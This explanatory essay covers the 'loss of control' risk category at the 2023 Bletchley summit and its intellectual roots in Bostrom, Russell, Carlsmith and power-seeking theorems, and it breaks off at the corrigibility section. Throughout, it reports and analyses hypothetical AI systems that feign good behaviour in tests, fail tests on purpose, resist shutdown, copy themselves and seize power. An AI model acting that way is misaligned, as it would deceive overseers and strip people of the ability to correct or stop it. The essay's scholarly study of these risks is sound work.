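# "Loss of control" at the 2023 Bletchley AI summit: where the category came from and what government language changed

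## The 2023 Bletchley summit and its two categories of risk

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named two categories of risk on which the meeting would concentrate, misuse and loss of control. It gave examples of misuse in which a "bad actor" gets help from AI with a biological or cyber attack, with developing dangerous technologies or with interfering in critical systems, and people may die. It described loss of control in a single line, as risks that "could emerge from advanced systems", meaning systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".

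That line contains no example of the risk and no mention of who might be harmed. A reader new to the subject would have learned only that the risk was related to "alignment", a technical term missing from the introduction's glossary.

Michelle Donelan, technology secretary under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, opened the summit. The government chose Bletchley for its symbolism. British codebreakers, including Alan Turing, worked there during the Second World War, and their machines became a blueprint for early programmable computers, as Perrigo reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). The House of Lords Library cited one of Turing's papers in a briefing for a parliamentary debate in January 2026 to show that worries about losing control of machines go back to the early days of computer science.

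About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), including ministers, academics, campaigners and the heads of the main AI companies. Officials had planned for around 100. The UK government had announced five objectives on 4 September: a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and the need to act, a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, areas for joint research, and a showcase of the good that safe AI could do.

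On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included China, the United States, India, Brazil, Japan, Nigeria, France and Germany. Official counts differ slightly. Ministers spoke of 28 governments in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the AI Safety Institute later counted the EU among 28 countries, but the published list has 29 names, including the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

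Nobody at Bletchley tried to negotiate enforceable rules. The companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models, though Perrigo pointed out that Sunak, who had announced something similar in June, did not explain what was new. The countries also backed a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. South Korea and France offered to host the next meetings.

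The two headline categories, misuse and loss of control, each had their own session. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme lists four roundtables on risk for the first day: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The organisers described the misuse session as a discussion of risks from "recent and next generation" models. For loss of control, they asked delegates to consider "whether and how" very advanced AI might bring it about in the future. They therefore treated misuse as a present or imminent danger and loss of control as a possibility still to be established. They left harms such as bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other forums, which drew a good deal of criticism.

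### Frontier AI, alignment and superintelligence

The UK government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Narrow AI does one job or a small set of jobs, such as playing chess. In late 2023 the frontier consisted mainly of large language models, which learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text and acquire other skills in the process. The government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published the week before the summit, gives the models underneath ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The organisers also included a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, and excluded general-purpose models that were less capable than the leading ones.

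Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the set of models it covers changes over time. A model that qualified in November 2023 drops out as stronger ones arrive, and one that nobody had yet built could qualify later without any change to the text. This suited a summit about risks that were mostly still to come. It also means that the term doesn't specify a fixed level of ability, so a warning about frontier AI in 2023 and the same warning in 2026 concern very different models.

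Fears about loss of control are largely about AI agents, which can take long sequences of actions without a person's involvement. A language model on its own answers a request with text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software, known as a scaffold, that prompts the model to plan towards a goal and carry out the plan step by step, using tools such as a web browser. The agents of late 2023 did this poorly. Officials noted in the discussion paper that they got stuck in loops and failed at crucial steps. But an agent that acts for hours between human checks gives people fewer chances to catch an error than a chatbot does.

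Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend. A system that fails this is misaligned. Alignment is difficult partly because of how developers build frontier models. An ordinary programmer writes instructions and can, at least in principle, trace what the program does back to them. The developer of a frontier model specifies a learning process, which produces hundreds of billions of numbers that not even the developer can read. Nobody can write a complicated wish such as "be helpful but do no harm" directly in code, so developers collect data about what people prefer, derive a score from the data, and train the model to get a high score. That score only approximates the wish. *Frontier AI* called the task of preventing unintended goals the "specification problem" and described it as unsolved.

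Suppose a video site wants to recommend videos that its users will be glad to have watched. Its engineers cannot measure gladness, so they train the recommender to maximise minutes of viewing instead. The recommender learns that videos which make people angry keep them watching, and it serves more of them. It does what the engineers trained it to do, but not what they intended. The UK government's list of misaligned systems already in use included recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients.

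But the site's engineers can still change the recommender or switch it off. Misalignment is therefore a much broader concept than loss of control, and officials even counted racial or gender bias in a model's output as "a kind of alignment problem". *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, correctly treated losing control of frontier AI as one prominent scenario of misalignment among others. A misaligned system becomes a control problem when people can no longer correct it, whether because it resists or because they depend on it too heavily.

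The phrase "our values and intentions" raises a further difficulty because people's values differ. A system that perfectly fits its developer's intentions may fit nobody else's. Officials briefly acknowledged this in the discussion paper and noted that the difficulty would remain even after a technical solution to the specification problem.

Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds human ability in practically every field that matters. The House of Lords Library similarly defines it as a hypothetical future AI that could outcompete humans in all cognitive tasks. The word appears in neither the government's introduction nor the Declaration. It comes up in the older academic argument, where the machine that escapes control is usually superintelligent from the start. Officials used a lower and vaguer threshold. In the discussion paper, they described "advanced general-purpose AI agents"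 that would do most economically valuable work better than human experts, and they reported sharp disagreement about when, if ever, anyone would build one. Whether the academic argument still holds at that lower threshold is a separate question.

### Who or what causes the harm

The simplest way to tell misuse from loss of control is to ask who or what causes the harm. In misuse, a person intends the harm and uses AI to cause it, as when a criminal uses a model to write convincing phishing emails. The model may be following instructions correctly, and the better it follows them, the worse the outcome. Defences against misuse therefore focus on users. Developers restrict access, watch for suspicious use and train models to refuse dangerous requests.

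Loss of control can cause harm that nobody intends. The UK government described two ways it might happen. People may gradually hand over important decisions to AI systems, because the systems are cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly or too risky. Later official documents call this passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the systems themselves act to increase their own influence and reduce that of humans. Officials said this requires both a disposition to take such actions and the capabilities to succeed when people try to stop them.

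The two routes can also reinforce each other. If a company or state has already given an AI system authority over its finances or infrastructure, the system has less control left to seize.

Some cases fall between the categories. Suppose a person instructs an AI agent to keep itself running, copy itself to new computers and hide from anyone who tries to shut it down. This looks like misuse because a person intended it. But the creator may then be no more able to recall the agent than anyone else, and it may do harm the creator didn't intend. The UK government's discussion paper covers such a case under loss of control, describing a bad actor who gives a system an objective, such as self-preservation, that causes it to reduce human control. It gives several possible motives, from terrorism to the belief that advanced AI would be humanity's natural successor. The House of Lords Library, drawing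 on the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, calls this "intentional" loss of control and adds a less sinister motive, the wish to protect a system from outside interference. It calls loss of control unintentional when misalignment is the cause.

The two categories also share some capabilities. The discussion paper covers autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and spread, in its chapter on misuse, as a concern about cyber attacks, and again in its chapter on loss of control. Persuasion also appears twice, as a means of spreading disinformation and as a way a system might manipulate the people who supervise it. A laboratory test showing that a model can replicate itself therefore does not establish which category of risk the model belongs to. That depends on where the goal came from, which is much harder to observe.

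In 2023, experts who disagreed about misuse mostly disputed the size of the risk, for example how much a model would add to what a would-be bioterrorist could already find with a search engine. Their disagreement about loss of control was over whether it could happen at all. Many thought it very unlikely, while many others thought a permanent and catastrophic loss of control was a real possibility. Officials ended the chapter by calling it a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". According to a note at its head, the discussion paper was not a statement of government policy.

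### The organisations behind the argument

Much of the thinking about loss of control came from a handful of small research groups in Oxford and in Berkeley, California.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary group at Oxford University, in 2005 to study "big-picture questions for human civilization" (Sandberg, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 2024). The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the closing statement gave "administrative headwinds" from the university's philosophy faculty as the reason.

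The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. It was founded in 2016, and CHAI (2022) gave its aim as AI systems over which people "can retain control even as they approach or exceed human-level decision-making capabilities". The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, in 2000. The Alignment Research Center, also a Berkeley non-profit, was co-founded by Paul Christiano, who had earlier run the language model alignment team at OpenAI. Its evaluation arm, ARC Evals, tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether the models could replicate on their own.

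The relevant British body was the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team inside the technology department led by the investor Ian Hogarth. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had announced £100 million for it. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and was renamed on 7 September 2023, eight weeks before the summit. That day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". At Bletchley, Sunak announced that it would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, which the next government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

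Of the four research groups, only the Alignment Research Center appears by name in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees. The list includes the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley, but it names organisations, not people, so it doesn't show who came from either. The Declaration, signed by 28 countries and the European Union, used the groups' vocabulary. It referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and Oxford and Berkeley researchers had used both "control" and "alignment" in their arguments for years. What did loss of control mean to the people who first argued that it was a risk, and what did it mean in the Declaration?

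## The Oxford argument that a superintelligence would escape control

Two wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park later warned that machines might outthink the people who built them. One was Alan Turing, who did so in two BBC radio broadcasts in 1951. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) was a talk for a Manchester discussion programme whose regular panellists included Max Newman and Peter Hilton, both colleagues from Bletchley. Turing said that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

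Turing did not explain how the machines would do it, or why. In the other, milder broadcast, he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that the human species would still feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The off switch works in this version, but people lose their standing. Bernardo Gonçalves, who has studied the broadcasts, thinks that Turing sincerely believed in the machines he described but hoped they would help to distribute power.

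I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Turing at Bletchley, argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that beat people at every intellectual activity, could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

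Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His proviso is strange, since it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. Good (1959) had put the matter differently a few years before in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He said that the explosion might lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Half a century later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted all the possible remedies into two groups, restraining a machine and giving it the right aims.

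### Why a clever machine need not share human goals

Neither Turing nor Good said why a machine would resist its makers. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave an answer that starts from the relation between intelligence and goals. He used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He also distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a machine could be a brilliant planner and have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

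Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could still pursue such a goal, though many people's first reaction is that a truly intelligent being would see how pointless it is. He used a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preference may well be irrational, but he could still plan superbly, and anyone predicting what a machine will do needs to know how well it plans. Even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would act on, a machine might be very powerful without being able to grasp them.

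Bostrom was arguing partly against people's habit of concluding too early that they understand AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) had complained of this habit in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford volume that Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom borrowed an example from the chapter, the old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had assumed that a creature with a wholly different evolutionary history would share his tastes. Bostrom thought an AI could be stranger than the insect, because the insect would at least have evolved and would probably want food and safety.

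The orthogonality thesis is only about whether an alien goal is possible. To argue that one was likely, Bostrom relied on a further claim, that a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build into a machine than human values. This made sense while he pictured programmers writing goals in code, since they would ultimately have to define a word like "happiness" in terms of mathematical operators and memory addresses. It makes less sense for a language model, which learns human concepts from human writing.

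But Bostrom had answered part of this point by 2014. He argued that a superintelligence with the goal of making people happy might understand that its programmers didn't mean for it to put electrodes in people's brains, but would still act on the goal it had rather than the one they meant to give it. Its understanding would mainly help it hide the difference until nobody could interfere. Evidence that a model understands human values is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it has them.

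### The aims that most goals have in common

The argument that even a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi could be dangerous rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence. It holds that a few intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom credited the idea to two papers by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot built to play chess. He argued that it would resist being turned off, because it could then play no more games, which would be very bad by its own standards. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources regardless of whom it hurt.

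Bostrom listed five such aims:

- staying in existence, because an agent that is still around can keep working on its goal;
- keeping its present goal, because an agent with a new goal will stop working on the old one;
- becoming more intelligent;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

The first two matter most for control, because when a system misbehaves, its operators will want to turn it off or change it. An agent with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent both, even if no one gave it a survival instinct.

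Omohundro had reached this conclusion through economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever being better off by its own standards. A standard theorem holds that an agent can rule out being exploited through flaws like this only by acting as if it maximised a "utility function", a score for how desirable each outcome is. Omohundro argued that a machine that could rewrite itself would remove its own inconsistencies and then guard its utility function against change.

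Bostrom relied much less on the theorem. He pointed out that an agent has little reason to remove its inconsistencies if it never expects to meet anyone who will exploit them, and that removing them takes effort. He also disliked Omohundro's word for these aims, "drives". People have no drive to file their tax returns, but they do it because not filing would cause trouble for almost any plan they have.

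He also conceded that an agent might deliberately change its own goals, for instance so that partners could trust it to keep a bargain. It might not collect resources if it lacked the technology to use them with little effort, or if equally strong rivals had already taken what was available. He said that nobody yet fully understood the strategic considerations that would affect how a superintelligence behaved if it suspected that others like it existed.

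Modest goals offer only limited protection. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add a little less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility and has no better use for its resources will keep checking. The example depends heavily on the agent being a maximiser, since one that stopped checking when it was 99% sure would not pose this threat.

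### From a head start to world domination

Bostrom (2014) admitted in *Superintelligence* that these theses matter little for weak agents, because people can easily control such agents. The danger comes from an agent that gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other strengths big enough for complete world domination. Whether a machine could get that far ahead depends mostly on how fast it improves.

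Bostrom wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as dI/dt = O/R, where O is "optimisation power", roughly the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. At first, all the effort comes from people. As the system becomes more capable, it contributes more of the effort, until at a crossover point it contributes more than all other contributors combined.

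In one of Bostrom's examples, human effort alone doubles the system's ability every 18 months, and the system becomes easier to improve as its ability rises. Once the system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and the system becomes a thousand times more capable within about 18 months. Bostrom offered these figures as an illustration. The result follows from the assumption that improvement gets easier, for which he had little evidence. He admitted that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software of a machine that had reached human level.

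He then compared this speed with the usual gap between rivals. For six Cold War technologies, including the fission bomb and satellite launch, the second country followed the first by one to 60 months. If a machine went from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began. If it took decades, several projects would probably reach superintelligence together.

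The cases in between are less obvious. For example, a transition might take a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader might be six months ahead. The leader would then finish at month 12, and its rival would reach the crossover at month 15. Bostrom argued that the leader could have disabled its rival by then, even though the two projects overlap for half a year.

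The argument for a sudden takeover depends mostly on this step, which is also the step most affected by the lower threshold that British officials chose in *Frontier AI*. An agent that did most work better than human experts would have the same reasons to avoid a shutdown as a superintelligence, but not necessarily the means. It might need many copies of itself, authority that people had already handed over, or a long time without anyone noticing. Bostrom's argument covers such an agent's motives much more fully than its chances of success.

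### The treacherous turn

Engineers usually test a new technology on a small scale and extend its use if nothing goes wrong. Bostrom argued that this method breaks down for a machine that can plan. Suppose a laboratory keeps an AI in a closed test environment and will release it only if it behaves well. The AI then has a reason to behave well whether or not it shares its makers' goals, because good behaviour gets it released. An AI with different goals might even fail some of the harder tests on purpose, to avoid alarming anyone with its progress.

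He called the moment when the AI stops pretending the "treacherous turn". While the AI is weak it cooperates, and does so more reliably as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough that human opposition would be useless, it strikes without warning. In his scenario, the public has by then spent years watching driverless cars crash less often and military robots hit fewer bystanders as their software improved, and has concluded that smarter machines are safer. That conclusion would be correct until an AI became strong enough to turn, and relying on it then would be disastrous.

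The turn can also happen without a long deception. Bostrom described an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the only way to do this is to give good answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal hasn't changed, and it never lied about it.

This is hard to fault as a warning against complacency, but it is hard to test as a prediction because good behaviour in tests counts neither for it nor against it. Bostrom allowed that monitors might still find evidence by reading an AI's internal processes and catching the "vulnerable moment" at which it first forms the intention to hide its aims. He cautioned that this might be impossible for some neural networks, whose workings are opaque. He added that this "may be a reason to avoid using such architectures",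 but developers went on to use neural networks for every leading frontier model.

### Restraining the machine or choosing its motives

Bostrom called the whole difficulty the "control problem". Economists have long studied how an employer can make sure that an employee serves the employer's interests. The sponsor of an AI project has this problem with its programmers, and can use background checks and audits. The control problem is the same difficulty between the project and the superintelligence it is building, where the usual techniques fail. The project must also solve it in advance and on the first try, because the finished machine would prevent any later correction. Stuart Russell, whom Bostrom thanked in the book, later used the phrase for his own version of the problem.

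One family of remedies, "capability control", limits what the machine can do. Its makers might put it in a box with no internet connection and a metal mesh to block radio signals. They might weaken it by restricting its hardware or information, or set tripwires that shut it down at the first sign of forbidden activity. They might also use rewards, and in Bostrom's most elaborate scheme the machine is built to value secret number sequences. Its operators release these one by one and destroy the rest if it disobeys.

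Each of these methods has a weakness. A completely isolated machine would be safe but useless, and anyone who talks to it may be persuaded or tricked into letting it out. Rewards work only if the machine trusts its operators to deliver them, and legal penalties don't deter an agent that nobody can punish. People could hardly be sure that a machine far cleverer than they are would not find a way round tripwires. Bostrom concluded that capability control was "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure". It might help while the machine was still developing, but unless people meant to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they would have to give it the right goals.

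The other family of methods, "motivation selection", shapes the machine's goals. Programmers could write down rules or values directly, though Bostrom thought this close to hopeless for anything ambitious. Even Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being leaves open what counts as harm and how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. Programmers could instead give the machine limited goals, such as answering questions with as little other effect on the world as possible. They could start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a detailed computer emulation of a human brain, and make it more intelligent. Or they could define the goal indirectly, as whatever people would have wished for after long and careful thought.

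Timing makes all of this harder. The makers have to give the machine a goal like human welfare after it is intelligent enough to represent the concept, but before it is superintelligent and would resist any change to the goal it already has.

Bostrom would have counted the control problem as solved if motivation selection succeeded completely, even if the result were a superintelligence that acted freely and that nobody could stop, because nobody would need to stop it. An official who understands loss of control as the inability to direct, correct or switch off an AI system might well count the same outcome as a loss of control, even though nothing bad had happened.

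### Putting a probability on it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom presented disaster as a "plausible default outcome" without special effort, but he gave no overall probability of catastrophe and wrote that many of his points were probably wrong. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same institute, gave numbers in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, within the next hundred years. He put the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten, which made AI the largest single risk on his list.

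Ord started from roughly even odds that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century. His overall estimate of one in ten therefore implies a risk of about one in five if such machines arrive. He presented the figures as his own judgement and warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimate became convenient to quote, but it reflects how persuasive Ord found Bostrom's argument and adds no evidence for it.

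Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about the period up to 2070 in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The report concerns systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or persuasion, and that make plans which take into account what power would let them do. These systems are much closer than those in Bostrom's book to the agents that British officials described two years later. Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a single superintelligence or a sudden intelligence explosion.

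| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
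| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying it had risen to more than 10%. Changing the third premise alone from 40% to 80% would double the original estimate.

Some critics think the method itself biases the estimate downward, a problem Yudkowsky has called the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost any event will look improbable to someone who splits it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability, particularly if they forget that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have happened, or overlook other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith had guarded against the first mistake by making each probability conditional on the premises before it. He also accepted that the true figure should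 be somewhat higher, to allow for disasters that do not fit all six premises.

Other critics thought 5% far too high. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad's was less than one in a million, while that of Nate Soares of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, was more than three in four. Since informed people can answer the same six questions and reach such different results, multiplying the answers is useful mainly for showing where they disagree. Much of Thorstad's disagreement was with the step from "power would be useful for this goal" to "the system will seize power on a catastrophic scale", which is a dispute about instrumental convergence.

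### Services in place of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing superintelligence as a single agent with its own goal. He argued that companies develop AI services to do particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a chip, and that each service has a limited task, a budget and an end point. In his view, enough of these services together could do everything a superintelligence could, including the research that makes better AI. The technology as a whole would then improve rapidly without any single machine that rewrites itself and tries to survive.

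If Drexler is right, Bostrom's argument has nothing to apply to. A translation service has no long-term plan that would require resources, and no reason to resist being replaced. Unlike the agent with 32 paperclips, it doesn't maximise anything beyond its task, and it stops when the task is done. Developers could also use some services to check the work of others.

Bostrom had considered "tool AIs" in 2014 and was not reassured, because a powerful search for solutions can find one that meets the formal criteria but violates people's unstated assumptions, whether or not anyone thinks of the software as an agent. The commercial reply is stronger. A customer who must approve every step has to pay for someone's time, so companies can profit from software that pursues a broad goal by itself. Carlsmith gave his premise about incentives an 80% chance of being true. Drexler did not deny that people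 could build such agents, but he claimed that they could get the benefits without them, and that a world already full of highly capable services would cope better with a rogue one. His objection succeeds against the idea that superintelligence must take the form of an agent, but it is much less reassuring if companies choose to build agents anyway.

### Philosophers on instrumental convergence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential Risk From AI and Orthogonality* (2021), said that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine needs general intelligence to outdo people at everything, but must have merely instrumental intelligence to keep pursuing a silly goal without ever reflecting on it. A machine with general intelligence, they argued, could also think about whether its goals were worth having. Bostrom's discussion of Parfit's man already contains a reply. A machine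 might reflect on its goal and still keep it, because it would judge any new goal by the standards of the old one. However, this shows only that such a machine is possible, and Müller and Cannon have a stronger case when they doubt that it would be typical.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the convergence thesis. He asked which kinds of choice a rational agent would tend to favour if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom had predicted, and also towards leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He did not find a bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list. Gallow concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

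Developers try to train systems to be helpful and to accept correction, which should make dangerous goals rarer than they would be if goals were picked at random. But developers also want systems that can carry out long, open-ended projects, for which money, computing power and continued operation are nearly always useful.

Christian Tarsney reached a more qualified view in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025). He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought the claim might predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options would give it more power without knowing its goals. The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Bostrom's superintelligence is such an agent, but the systems that officials had in mind at Bletchley might not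 be, because they would be surrounded by people and other machines.

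## The Berkeley argument about machine objectives and the off switch

In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), Stuart Russell, the founder of CHAI at Berkeley, traced the danger to the way engineers normally build AI, which he called the "standard model". People write down a fixed objective, and the machine works out how best to achieve it. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell argued that the first step is at fault because people can hardly ever state what they want completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games.

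The rules of Go define winning exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of success for running a hospital or a news feed. A weak machine with a badly stated objective does little damage before its engineers correct it, but a stronger one finds more ways to satisfy the objective at the expense of everything its makers forgot to mention. Russell compared this with stories about a genie, in which the third wish always has to undo the first two. In his account, the machine doesn't have to become conscious or invent its own goals to cause harm, because people gave it the harmful objective.

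Russell's September 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of social media software that maximises clicks. The software can do this by learning what people like, but it can also change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, in which case improving the algorithm would make the result worse.

### Wiener's warning and the gorilla problem

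Russell built on a warning by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that anyone who uses a machine that people cannot effectively interfere with once it has started needs to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what people actually want, and not just a "colorful imitation" of it. He imagined the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output. By the time the owner finds out he should have stopped production six months earlier, he has a ruinous stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

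Wiener was mainly worried about speed. Draughts programs of the time could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and he thought people might understand what a fast machine was doing only long after it had finished. The factory's off switch works, but the owner doesn't know in time that he should use it. Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both highly intelligent and completely obedient. He compared it to a Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, who must often have directed his master. But he did not explain why a machine with a simple purpose, such as making bottles, would resist its owner.

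In his "gorilla problem", Russell asked how people could keep power forever over machines more intelligent than themselves. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent.

The gorilla problem is a good reason to ask how people would stay in charge, but it doesn't show that they would fail, because gorillas did not design human beings and had no say in what human beings would want. Russell also rejected the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which machines will one day overtake people. He pointed out that a chess program plans very well but remembers nothing, while a search engine remembers very well but doesn't plan.

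Russell argues that a machine would resist being switched off, using the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. In Russell's slides, it also has a reason to use a Taser on the other customers at Starbucks. The argument is an instance of Bostrom's instrumental convergence.

### A theorem about power

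Some critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thought that such fears came from treating machines as if they had human instincts. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, used mathematics to find out whether an incentive to gain power could arise without any such instinct. Two of the five authors worked at Berkeley. They studied agents in a simplified world called a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states. Each state gives the agent some reward, and an agent with an "optimal policy" always acts so as to collect as much reward as possible. They defined the agent's power in a state s as:

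POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

This formula defines an agent's power as how well it could do from its current state, averaged over many goals it might have. The reward function R sets how much reward each state gives, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state's reward, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

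Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because the better of two draws is 2/3 on average.

Turner and colleagues' theorem is about how often seeking power is optimal. For any reward function, they considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. They proved that, in worlds with certain symmetries, at least as many shuffles make it optimal to keep more options open as make it optimal to give them up. So in many worlds where someone can switch the agent off, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off, provided that the agent maximises its long-run average reward.

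For example, suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is "off", and each gives a different reward. "Off" has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. With thousands of states, the proportion is tiny. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

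This answers the objection that the idea rests on human instincts. But the authors acknowledged that real developers try to choose good reward functions, so the result, like Gallow's randomly picked desires, is a poor guide to how often developers would produce a power-seeking system. The authors also said that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated settings, and that they did not yet understand when an agent's pursuit of power would take power away from others. An agent might keep its options open without harming anyone.

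*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result beyond optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, as long as a change of settings can redirect them towards many different outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function used in their training. A language model may instead have picked up habits that earned reward in training, without working out how to get more of it. The theorem cannot establish which of these a given model does.

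### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

If most goals give a machine a reason to avoid its off switch, designers could try to cancel that reason. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied how. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at MIRI in Berkeley, and their co-author Stuart Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. They called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and gave four minimum requirements:

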